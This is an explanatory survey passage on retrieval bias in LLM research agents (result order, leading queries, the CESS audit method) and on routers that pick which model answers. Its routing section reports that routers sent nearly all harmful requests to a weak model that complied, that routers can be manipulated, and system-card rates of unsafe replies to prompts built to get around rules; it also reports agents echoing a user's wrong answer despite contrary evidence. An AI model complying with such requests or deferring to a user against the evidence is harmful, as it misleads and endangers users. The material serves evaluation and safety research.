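| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | 15.1 to 27.8 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 11.0 to 22.5 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 7.2 to 22.6 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 4.1 to 12.1 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned an empty response 40 times when the misleading document came first and 34 times when the correct one did. Among the 135 questions it answered in both conditions, the effect was 9.6 points. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the true effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, so its direction is unknown.

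GLM-5's small effect is also deceptive, because the model declined to choose in 89% of runs, usually a reasonable response to conflicting sources. When the misleading document came first, GLM-5 committed to an answer only about 17 times in 200, and nearly all of those answers followed that document and were wrong.

### Three tool calls

Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without a search tool, and varied which document came first. The effect disappeared for nine of the ten models, including Fable 5, and the estimates for those nine were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3-Next, the effect was 7.5 points.

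The two tests differ in more than whether the model searched, so they don't establish that searching makes models more sensitive to order than reading does. In the full-evidence test, a model could see that three documents named Ashdown and two named Morrow. An agent that searched saw one document for each name and had only three tool calls, with each search and each document opened counting as one. After its first search, it could open both documents and then had to answer, or it could search again and open just one. The documents' texts looked much alike, so they gave the agent little help. When the researchers asked Haiku 4.5 to tell the two kinds apart, it was right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing.

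The search test is therefore close to a tie, and the agents favoured whichever document came first, much as shopping agents did with identical products. Agents with a larger budget could look for more documents, which might well reduce the effect. That makes these results more relevant to a cheap assistant that searches once or twice than to the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which often made more than 20 searches per question.

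The size of the effect also depends on the interface. Earlier versions of the test enforced the budget differently and sometimes changed which documents appeared on the first page. Across these versions, the estimate ranged from 7 to 36 points for Opus 5 and from about 8 to 28 for GLM-5. The estimates were positive for every model in every version.

### Errors before and after opening the correct document

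Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave many more wrong answers when the misleading document came first, but for different reasons. Opus 5 opened the correct document in only 58 of those 200 runs, and all its wrong answers came from the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69% of them.

Result order, then, affected Opus 5 by influencing which documents it read. When the agent didn't open the lower document, the effect was the same as if that document were missing. But order affected GPT-5.6 Sol even when it had both documents. Having the scaffold return both documents in full might help Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely to need training or instructions to report that its sources conflict.

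The zero for Opus 5 doesn't prove that making it open the correct document would prevent every error. The agent chose what to open, and it may have opened the second document mainly when it already had doubts about the first. Snippets also often revealed the first name of the person in question, so an agent could notice the conflict without opening anything. Xiao and Yu checked a sample of responses and found that eight of the 61 Opus 5 responses counted as errors mentioned the wrong person without choosing that person. Removing these cases lowered the effect of result order from 26 to 23 points.

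The rates in the table can also be misleading about where most errors occur. Xiao and Yu class Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5 because Sonnet 4.6 was wrong every time it failed to open the correct document and only 16% of the time when it did. But it failed to open the document just 10 times. About 30 of its 40 errors came after it had opened the document, so opening it every time would remove at most a quarter of the errors.

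The decider can handle conflicting documents better than the ranker, because it can report the conflict or keep looking. Putting the correct document first would have prevented most of the errors of both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a ranker cannot determine which of two equally relevant documents is true, so it will sometimes put the wrong one first.

### Queries and early results that steer the search

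An agent's queries can also cause a retriever to miss evidence. In another experiment by Xiao and Yu, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The agents had eight tool calls and a keyword search tool. The suggestion raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's queries that contained the wrong person's name from 14% to 79%. The share of runs in which its searches found evidence for the right answer fell from 76% to 21%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points.

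The search tool was the same throughout and correctly returned documents that matched the query, so a test of the retriever with fixed queries would have found nothing wrong. Accuracy fell because some agents repeated the user's guess in their queries and the retriever matched those queries literally. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no significant loss of accuracy.

Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same instruction led MiniMax M2.5 to open contrary evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Its main problem was that it often repeated the user's wrong answer even after reading documents that contradicted it.

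Misleading results early on can also cause an agent to stop searching before the results improve. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu made an agent's first five searches return mostly documents that led to a dead end, after which the search tool worked normally. Opus 5 reached a normal search in 99.5% of runs, but Qwen3-Next did so in only 12.5%. In runs that got that far, every agent except Haiku 4.5 usually found the productive route, at rates of at least 77%. The agents had 12 tool calls in all, so some may have used them up opening documents before they reached a normal search.

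### Papers that similarity searches miss

An agent may never find some useful documents, however many queries it tries. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 lead authors which earlier papers had inspired, or could have inspired, the projects behind 207 recent computer science papers. A system then received a research question as it stood at the start of a project and had to find those earlier papers in a collection of 190,896. Its score was the share of them that it placed in its top 20.

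An agent built on GPT-4.1 that searched with Gemini Embedding 2 scored 0.42. This was slightly less than the retriever scored on its own, about 0.44 averaged over all 894 questions, so the agent's extra queries and reasoning did not improve the result. The paper's abstract gives the retriever's score as 0.48, but that score belongs to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which the agent did not use.

The agent came across only 46% of the credited papers during its search, and it left some of these out of its final 20. Its score of 0.42 suggests that it discarded roughly one in ten of the credited papers it had found, although the score and the 46% are different kinds of average. In the formula for a shortlist, r × q, r would be 0.46 and q about 0.9. Finding every credited paper could have doubled the agent's score, whereas keeping all the ones it found would have raised it by only a few points.

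Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by reranking the retriever's top 20 results with and without the missing papers added. The stronger the reranker, the more it gained from the additions, so a better reranker is of limited use if the retriever doesn't find those papers.

The credited papers were hard to retrieve because they didn't look especially relevant. Papers that the authors had considered and rejected were at least as similar to the research question, both in wording and in embedding similarity. Rewriting the question didn't consistently help, and letting the agent read more than the abstracts changed its score by at most 0.04. New queries about the same topic apparently kept returning the same kinds of papers.

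A model can avoid this limit if it can generate the right search terms from the start. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 0.5 even with grep, which finds only exact text patterns, while GPT-4.1 scored less than 0.1 with it. But Fable 5.1's training data may have included the finished papers, so its queries could reflect memorization more than insight.

The benchmark probably also favours similarity searches. The authors judged only papers they had cited in their own work and papers returned by BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so an agent would get no credit for finding an inspiring paper outside that set. This may explain why Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat Gemini Embedding 2 by 0.51 to 0.46 on the narrower questions, where 44% of the credited papers were uncited, but not on the broad ones, where nearly all were cited.

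Almost half of the credited papers came from outside the project's subject area. If similarity search misses these papers more often than those from within the area, agents that rely on it will tend to keep researchers inside their own fields. Comparing the retriever's scores on the two groups would show whether it has this bias, which an average score could hide.

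## An audit of the evidence a research agent reads

A report can mislead even if all its citations are accurate, because the agent that wrote it may have read mostly one side of the evidence. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial systems on 303 questions, 168 of them about debated topics. In GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches for many rounds before writing a long report, 79.1% of citations were accurate and 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in the listed sources. Yet 54.7% of its answers to the debate questions argued only one side. Leading questions may partly explain this, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels.

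Checking each claim against its citation would not reveal the problem. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out that the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They check claims against the wider literature instead, but even PhD-level experts, working alone, judged only 60.8% of test claims correctly in reports on their own fields. A report that passed this check could still omit studies with opposing findings.

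*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits what a research agent reads instead of the report it writes. The paper estimates what the agent would have found if it had read everything available to it.

### The pool average and the opened average

The audit starts with a fixed pool of N documents. Each document has a score Y between −1 and 1, whose sign shows which side of the question it supports. The pool average is the mean of all the scores:

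pool average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

The opened average is the mean over only the documents the agent opened. The researchers measure how much an estimate depends on document order by running the search twice on the same pool, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first. The absolute difference between the two estimates is the ranking sensitivity. An estimate that is always zero has a ranking sensitivity of zero, so the audit also needs to measure error, which is the estimate's distance from the pool average.

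The scores come from two existing datasets. In MS2, a collection of medical reviews, a study's score is the probability that it reports a significant increase in some outcome minus the probability that it reports a significant decrease. In PERSPECTRUM, a collection of debatable claims, a document scores +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it undermines it, and a value between the two if it does both.

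Every document counts equally in the pool average, so a small study counts as much as a large trial, and three articles repeating one finding count three times. An auditor can set other weights in advance. Whatever the weights, the average describes the available documents, which may be wrong.

### Weighting by inverse probability

If a search favours supporting documents, each opposing document it opens must also represent others it skipped. Inverse-probability weighting does this by dividing each observation by the probability of making it. Survey statisticians have used the idea since the 1950s. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) describes its use in systematic reviews to estimate how many relevant documents remain and decide when to stop screening.

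Suppose a pool has four documents with scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the pool average is 0. The agent opens one of them, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The opened average is +1 in 80% of runs and −1 in 20%, which gives 0.6 over many runs. The weighted estimate divides the score by N times the probability of selection:

supporting document opened: 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625

opposing document opened: −1 / (4 × 0.1) = −2.5

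Over many runs, the weighted estimate averages 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is correct. But the estimate from any single run is still far off, and −2.5 is outside the scale. On average it misses by 1, exactly as much as the opened average does.

The method that Xiao and colleagues propose, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), reduces this variance by predicting every document's score before the search begins. It then applies the weights only to the prediction errors:

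raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × sum over rounds of (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

The first term, m̄, is the average prediction for the whole pool, including documents the agent never opens. K is the maximum number of rounds. Yₜ − mₜ is the prediction error for the document opened in round t, and pₜ is the probability of selecting that document. The example above used predictions of zero. With predictions of 0.8 for the supporting documents and −0.8 for the opposing ones, the two possible estimates would be 0.125 and −0.5. Their probability-weighted average would still be 0, and their spread would be a fifth of what it was in the earlier example.

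The last factor, sₜ, is the probability that the search reaches round t. If 75% of an agent's runs stop after one document, only 25% reach a second round, so the formula gives the evidence from that round four times the weight.

Over many runs, the raw estimate averages out to the pool average even if the predictions are poor, provided that the logged probabilities are correct and every document and every round has some chance of occurring. In simulations with a biased search, the average error stayed within about 0.01 of zero, compared with at least 0.08 without the selection weights.

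Since a single run can still be far off, CESS keeps only part of the correction:

CESS estimate = m̄ + λ × (raw estimate − m̄)

It also cuts off values below −1 or above 1. Reducing the correction is called shrinkage, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction remains. In the example with predictions of zero and λ = 0.5, the two estimates become 0.3125 and −1. Their average is 0.05 instead of 0, but the typical error falls from 1 to 0.45. The example is favourable to shrinkage because a prediction of zero happens to match the pool average. If the model had predicted 0.5 for every document, shrinkage would have pulled the estimates towards the wrong value.

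### Results on a public agent and on medical reviews

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, running on the language model Qwen2.5-32B. They replaced its search tool with one that drew documents from PERSPECTRUM at random with known probabilities, and left its planning, query writing and report writing unchanged. The agent researched each of 36 claims six times, three times with supporting documents ranked first and three times with opposing documents first, for 216 runs. Each run had four searches, and the main analysis used the first two documents selected.

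The medical test used 200 MS2 questions with about 16 studies each. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, did four rounds of searching under each of three document orders, for a total of 1,200 runs.

| Estimate | Public agent: error | Public agent: ranking sensitivity | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: ranking sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened average | 0.573 | 0.585 | 0.174 | 0.245 |
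| Predictions alone | 0.240 | 0 | 0.257 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.305 | 0.149 | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 | 0.158 | 0.148 |

Compared with the opened average, CESS reduced error by 60.1% and ranking sensitivity by 87.2% on the public agent. On the medical reviews, it reduced them by 9.2% and 39.4%.

Predictions made before the search account for about 97% of the 60.1% improvement, so little of it came from anything the agent read. The correction contributed more to the drop in ranking sensitivity, removing three-quarters of the sensitivity before shrinkage. Shrinkage with λ = 0.5 then halved the remainder, as it would halve any difference between the two orders.

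The medical result is smaller but depends more on the search. The predictions and the correction without shrinkage were both worse than the opened average, but combining them gave the lowest error. The opened average was also harder to improve on, because four rounds could cover a quarter of the studies. After one round, a version of CESS that chose λ separately for each question reduced error by about 41% for both models.

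A longer test was less favourable to CESS. In searches of up to ten rounds on 36 PERSPECTRUM claims, CESS had an error of 0.310, compared with 0.411 for the opened average, but a much simpler estimate had an error of 0.243. That estimate moved the opened average three-quarters of the way towards the mean pool average of earlier questions. CESS also misjudged whether the pool was supporting, opposing or neutral more often than the opened average did, in 52% of cases compared with 42%.

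The selection weights made the estimates much less dependent on the ranker but no more accurate. When the researchers recalculated the estimates from the same runs as if every document had been equally likely to be selected, ranking sensitivity rose from 0.161 to 0.435, while error barely changed, from 0.310 to 0.307.

Comparisons with a simple shrinkage method in 28 settings support this reading. At equal error, CESS was less sensitive to ranking than the shrinkage method in 10 settings and more sensitive in none. At equal sensitivity, it had higher error in 10 settings and lower error in three. The remaining differences were too uncertain to show which method did better.

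An auditor who can score the whole pool doesn't need any of these estimates. CESS is useful when scoring takes a lot of time or money, for instance because an expert has to read each study.

### Correcting a conclusion and attributing a cause

Suppose a second ranker reverses the preference in the four-document example, so that the agent opens each opposing document with probability 0.4 and each supporting one with probability 0.1. Over many runs, the opened average is then −0.6 instead of 0.6. Switching rankers changes this average by 1.2 on a scale that is 2 wide, which is the ranker's component effect on what the agent reads. But the weighted estimate averages 0 with either ranker, so comparing the weighted estimates would suggest that the ranker has no effect.

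Xiao and colleagues prove that this happens with any estimate that recovers the pool average under every search policy, meaning every rule for choosing documents and stopping. For any two such policies g and h:

E[estimate under g] − E[estimate under h] = pool average − pool average = 0

An auditor who sees two corrected estimates agree could easily report that the ranking made no difference, when in fact the correction removed the difference. Measuring the ranker's effect requires running the agent with each ranker and comparing the opened averages.

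The researchers used such interventions to study how agents choose documents and when they stop. On 200 MS2 questions, the documents were chosen either by the agent's usual process or uniformly at random, and the search either stopped when the agent decided or ran for ten rounds. With two models and three repeats of all four combinations, this made 4,800 runs. Let A₀₀ be the opened average with random choice and ten rounds. A₁₀ changes only the choice of documents, and A₀₁ changes only the stopping rule:

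selection effect = A₁₀ − A₀₀

stopping effect = A₀₁ − A₀₀

The researchers scored each effect for consistency, with 1 meaning that repeated runs of a question always show the same effect. The selection effect scored about 0.68 for both models, but the stopping effect scored about 0.10. Agents that could stop did so after about five rounds on average, which might shift the evidence on a given question one way in one run and the other way in the next. A single run is therefore poor evidence that stopping early distorted a report.

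As the theorem predicts, differences between CESS estimates were a poor guide to the measured selection effects, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24. When the researchers replayed the same queries in every condition, the correlations were close to zero (−0.03 and 0.09).

### Tracing the influence of early steps

Interventions can also show which of an agent's steps affect its answers. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, studied an agent that wrote queries, summarised the results and updated its conclusions. They added randomness to one of these steps in one round, kept everything else as predictable as they could, and ran each of 20 questions ten times. At the higher of two randomness settings, two runs of the same question gave different answers about 55% of the time with randomness in the first round and 35% with it in the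 third. Randomness in updating the conclusions generally had the largest effect.

This suggests that fixing the search alone won't make an agent consistent. But the study measures variation, which wouldn't reveal bias in an agent that reads the same one-sided page every time. The researchers also chose a search service that returns consistent results, so the comparison doesn't measure the retriever's effect.

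Xiao and Yu tested whether agents stay on the wrong track because their early work was unsuccessful or because their history is long. They gave agents a made-up record of ten search steps that led to a dead end, or an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next moved on to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the neutral record but only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models were 4 to 17 percentage points less likely to move on after the dead end than after the neutral record, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference.

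A poor starting belief can also mislead an agent. *DeepRewind* (2026) started Open Deep Research, running on GPT-4o, from the least plausible of five competing beliefs. Later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions the agent accepted along the way.

### Documents the agent could never open

Weighting can't correct for a document that had no chance of selection, because no run ever reveals its score. CESS then gives an interval instead of a single estimate. If a share ρ of the pool is out of reach and the reachable documents average a, the pool average lies between

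(1 − ρ) × a − ρ and (1 − ρ) × a + ρ

The lower limit assumes that every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper limit assumes that every one scores +1. With a = 0.4 and a quarter of the pool unreachable, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so the pool leans towards support whatever those documents contain. With half unreachable, the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the pool could lean either way. Uncertainty about a would widen both intervals.

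In one simulation, the search tool always made the same choice in the same situation, so only 3.6% of documents were reachable on average. The interval contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but it was about 1.93 wide out of a possible 2, so it ruled out almost none of the possible values.

### Logged probabilities, fixed pools and newer models

Search tools often return the same results every time they receive the same query, as the one in that simulation does. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that methods that depend on randomness in the logs are severely biased when the ranker that produced the logs has none. *Beyond IPS* (2026) evaluates new rankers for advertising systems that never recorded their selection probabilities. It replays the new rankers on old logs and assumes that people would respond to the same ad in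 the same way. Replay is harder with a research agent's logs, because a different document may lead the agent to a different next query, whose results the logs don't contain.

Developers could instead build some randomness into the search tool. *Active Testing* (2021), an earlier method for estimating a model's error from a few test items, gives every item a minimum probability of being picked so that no weight becomes too large. If a search tool picked a document uniformly at random 10% of the time, no selection weight could exceed 10. The tool would waste roughly one search in ten, since a random document is usually irrelevant unless the pool is already narrow.

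An audit is also limited by the pool of articles it examines. *MetaSyn* (2026) compared AI-written reviews with 86 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Its best retriever supplied 200 articles per review, including 91.7% of the studies in the original analyses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 listed only 48–51% of the original studies in their reports. An audit of those 200 articles could show whether the omitted studies had opposite findings, but it couldn't detect bias in what the retriever missed. Auditors therefore shouldn't build the pool with the retriever they want to test.

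The correction formula applies to any model, but its gains were measured on Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, which are small and now old. Newer models are still sensitive to order, as the swapped search results in the previous section showed, but nobody has measured how much CESS would help them.

The average across the documents an agent opened can also look balanced when its conclusion is wrong. In Xiao and Yu's test where a user suggests a wrong answer, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened contrary evidence almost as often as without the suggestion, yet their accuracy fell by 21 and 15 percentage points. An auditor therefore also has to compare the agent's conclusion with the documents it read.

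## Routers that choose which model answers

Some providers use a router to choose which model answers each request, so the model behind a chatbot or search agent can change from one request to the next. Large models are slow and expensive, and many requests don't need one. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, studied routing between GPT-4, at about 3.2 cents per question, and the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, at about 0.13 cents. At those prices, sending 70% of questions to Mixtral would cut the bill by two-thirds.

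### How a router works

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, describe the usual goal as maximising λQ − C, where Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost, and λ is how much the operator values quality. For a single request, this means using the strong model when

λ × expected gain in quality > extra cost

The router has to estimate the gain from using the strong model before either model answers. RouteLLM, an open-source set of routers, learned to do this from 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. For each new request, it predicts the probability that the strong model's answer would win such a comparison. If the threshold is 0.6, a request with a predicted probability of 0.7 goes to the strong model, and one with 0.5 goes to the cheap model. Raising the threshold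 saves more money because more requests go to the cheap model.

Other routers predict whether the cheap model will answer correctly. Neither kind of prediction measures how much harm a bad answer would do, so a wrong film title can count as much as a wrong drug dose.

### Failure rates in a routed system

Suppose a company's flagship model fails on 0.1% of requests and its small model on 2%, and the router sends 70% of requests to the small one (invented figures). The system's failure rate is

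0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.43%

A million requests would then produce 14,300 failures, 14,000 of them (98%) from the small model. If the company did most of its safety testing on the flagship and quotes a failure rate of 0.1%, its users experience failures about 14 times as often as that rate implies. Eliminating the flagship's failures would lower the system's rate only from 1.43% to 1.40%, while halving the small model's failures would lower it to 0.73%.

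The router's component effect is 1.33 percentage points compared with always using the flagship. It is zero compared with sending a random 70% of requests to the small model, because the calculation assumes that the router's choices are unrelated to risk.

In practice, they usually do. Suppose 10% of requests are risky. The small model fails on 11% of risky requests and 1% of the rest, while the flagship fails on 0.55% and 0.05%, so their average failure rates are still 2% and 0.1%. The table shows failures per million requests for three routers that each send 70% of traffic to the small model and therefore cost about the same.

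| Where the risky requests go | Failures on risky requests | Failures on other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to the small model | 7,865 | 6,435 | 14,300 |
| All to the flagship | 550 | 7,100 | 7,650 |
| All to the small model | 11,000 | 6,150 | 17,150 |

The total slightly more than doubles between the best router and the worst, but failures on risky requests rise twentyfold. Testing each model separately would give 2% and 0.1% in all three cases, so the company can tell the cases apart only by running risky requests through the whole system or by recording where the router sends them.

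### Routing by topic

Kassem and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether routers respond to a request's difficulty or just to its subject. It covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, 17 types of everyday instruction, requests containing personal information, and harmful requests that a model should refuse. Many of the tasks are deliberately easy, such as sums with a single operation, and an efficient router would send these to the cheap model because it can do them as well as the strong one.

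They tested three RouteLLM routers, which predict preferences in different ways. One uses matrix factorisation, a technique common in recommender systems, another uses the small language model BERT, and the third uses Llama 3 8B. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, one that chooses between two Meta models and one that chooses between two Anthropic models. The table shows the percentage of requests that each router sent to the stronger model.

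| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple maths | Translation | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 55 | 48 |
| Random choice | 57 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 55 | 50 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 69 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

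The open-source routers sent nearly all code, maths and translation requests to the strong model, however easy they were. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. When Kassem and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 for the matrix-factorisation router, the share of maths questions going to the strong model fell from 100% to zero, and requests in other categories, such as role play, moved to the weak model too.

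Overusing the strong model only wastes money. The matrix-factorisation router's handling of harmful requests is more worrying, because it sent 48 of the 50 to the weak model, Mistral 7B. When the requests were plainly worded, GPT-4o refused all of them and Mistral 7B complied with all of them. The combined system would therefore comply with 96%, compared with none for GPT-4o alone and about half for a random router. A company that had tested only GPT-4o would have expected no failures on these requests.

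The pattern probably comes from the training data, since 45 of those 48 requests closely resembled examples in it. People comparing two answers may prefer a helpful answer over a refusal, which would teach a router that the weaker model is good enough for such requests. Kassem and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their account of how the harmful examples were labelled is inconsistent, so the cause remains uncertain. People can also manipulate routers, so a provider can't rely on one to keep harmful requests away from a poorly protected model.

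Mistral 7B is old and unusually permissive, so this is close to a worst case. Refusing a request takes little ability, so sending harmful requests to a cheap model does no damage if that model reliably refuses them. The Bedrock router for Anthropic models sent 90% of the harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku, but the study didn't measure how often Haiku complied, so the 10% in the table is not evidence that this system was unsafe.

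### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

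GPT-5's router failed on its first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying the router was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. The models had not changed. In the same announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman promised to adjust the router's decision boundary and to make it clearer which model was answering.

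Many complaints were about losing ChatGPT's older models, which GPT-5 had replaced, rather than about the fault. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users had come to treat those models as therapists or friends. OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o. It also let people bypass the router by choosing the fast or the reasoning model themselves (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

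In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, and made the fast model their default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the change was meant to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), which summarises WIRED's reporting, says the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but OpenAI removed it because it reduced the number of daily users, who preferred quick answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that a slower answer is often better.

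The router also affected safety, because the two models differed in how safely they responded. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often each model gave a safe response to prompts written to get around its rules.

| Type of prompt | Unsafe responses, reasoning model | Unsafe responses, fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
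| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

If a random 7% of the prompts about non-violent crime reached the reasoning model, the system would respond unsafely to 6.2% of them, compared with 6.6% if there were no router. If the router detected such prompts and sent them all to the reasoning model, the figure would be 0.5%. The router's value for safety therefore depended almost entirely on which 7% of requests it sent to the reasoning model. These prompts are deliberate attacks, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower. In December, the free plan's default also changed to a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to which these scores don't apply.

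A user moved to a smaller model by a usage limit may get less help but also be misled less often. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the GPT-5 reasoning model without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly. Its mini version answered only 22% correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers (26%) because it declined to answer about half the questions.

During 2026, OpenAI phased out automatic switching for paying individuals too. It made switching an option in the settings in March and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September, but kept the ability to switch models for safety. By late October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, most users chose how much the model should think, though Business customers could still turn on automatic extra thinking. Free and Go users had a "Think" button, which made a small model reason for longer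 but did not give them access to the larger one.

ChatGPT still assigns some requests automatically. It may move people to another model when they reach a limit, and since April 2026 it has used a quicker process for common questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. But much of what the router used to decide now depends on a person's subscription, which limits the models they can choose. A free user with a difficult medical question stays with the small model, even when a better one is clearly needed.

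### Sensitive conversations

The best argument for routing is that it can provide a more careful model when a conversation needs one, without making everyone else wait or pay for it. According to OpenAI's system card, reasoning helps its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. In the table of hypothetical figures above, sending all risky requests to the flagship cut failures by almost half at no extra cost.

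By early October 2025, ChatGPT's router was sending messages to a reasoning model when the user seemed acutely distressed or the subject was otherwise sensitive. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that an updated fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now handled these messages as well as the reasoning model did. The router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that people in distress would get help sooner. The best model for a message depends on the kind of message, and it can change when a company retrains a model.

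This switching overrides the user's choice. Someone who selected an older model because they like its manner may get replies from a different one just when they are upset. In October 2025, ChatGPT told users which model was active if they asked, which helps only those who suspect a switch. A later OpenAI help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, says that when the fast model passed a request to the reasoning model, users might not see any sign of the switch if the reasoning was brief.

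Most of the people a safety router switches to another model may not be in distress. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 messages show acute distress, and that the router detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then switches 1,089 messages, of which only about 8% come from someone in distress. If the replacement model is good, a needless switch does much less harm than a needless refusal, so a provider can reasonably accept many false alarms. Users who notice a needless switch may still resent it, and some might avoid mentioning their feelings so that they can keep the model they chose.

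To measure the benefit, OpenAI could have both models reply to the same flagged conversations and ask clinicians to compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. It would also need to sample unflagged conversations, because routing doesn't protect the people the router misses.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Uddin and Bauer developed a way to limit how often a router makes answers worse. Their router estimates the probability that sending a question to the cheap model is safe, and sends it there if the estimate is above a threshold. A violation occurs when the cheap model answers one of these questions incorrectly and the expensive model would have answered it correctly.

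To set the threshold, they test the router on questions for which they already know how both models did. The violation rate in this sample might be low by chance, so they calculate an upper confidence limit on the rate and choose the lowest threshold that keeps this limit within a set tolerance. For example, suppose the tolerance is 30% and 50 of the 200 questions above a threshold are violations. The observed rate is 25% and the 90% upper limit is about 29%, so the threshold passes. With 55 violations, the limit would be about 32% and the threshold would fail.

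On grade-school maths questions, with a tolerance of 30%, the method sent 36.7% of questions to Mixtral, and the violation rate among them was 28.0%. It cost 35% less than always using GPT-4. Picking the threshold without a safety margin saved 58%, but the violation rate was 31.7%, above the tolerance. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the method sent 90.3% of questions to Mixtral with a violation rate of 19.1%, within a tolerance of 20%.

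The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the violation rate among questions sent to the cheap model will stay within the tolerance. The 90% applies to the draw of the sample used to set the threshold, so up to one in ten calibrations could produce a router that exceeds the tolerance for as long as it runs. The tolerances are also very loose. In the maths test, about 10% of all questions got a wrong answer that GPT-4 would have got right.

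The definition of a violation leaves out cases where both models are wrong. If both recommend the same dangerous drug dose, the answer counts as safe because the router has made nothing worse. The guarantee therefore limits only the harm that routing adds, and the system's total failure rate could be much higher.

It also covers only the average. A violation rate of 5% could mean 4% for 95% of the questions and 24% for the other 5%, which might all concern one medical condition or come from speakers of one language. Every violation counts equally, however serious it is.

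Rare failures are much harder to control. To certify a violation rate below 0.1% with 90% confidence, a developer would need at least 2,302 labelled requests above the threshold without a single violation. The router would also have to be very good at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Uddin and Bauer show that the tolerance is achievable only if some threshold lets through safe requests at a sufficiently higher rate than unsafe ones. The required ratio is

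C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

where π is the share of all requests that the cheap model can safely handle, and α is the tolerance. In the maths test, C was only 1.28. For a small model with a 2% violation rate and a tolerance of 0.1%, C is about 20, so the router would have to let through safe requests at 20 times the rate of unsafe ones.

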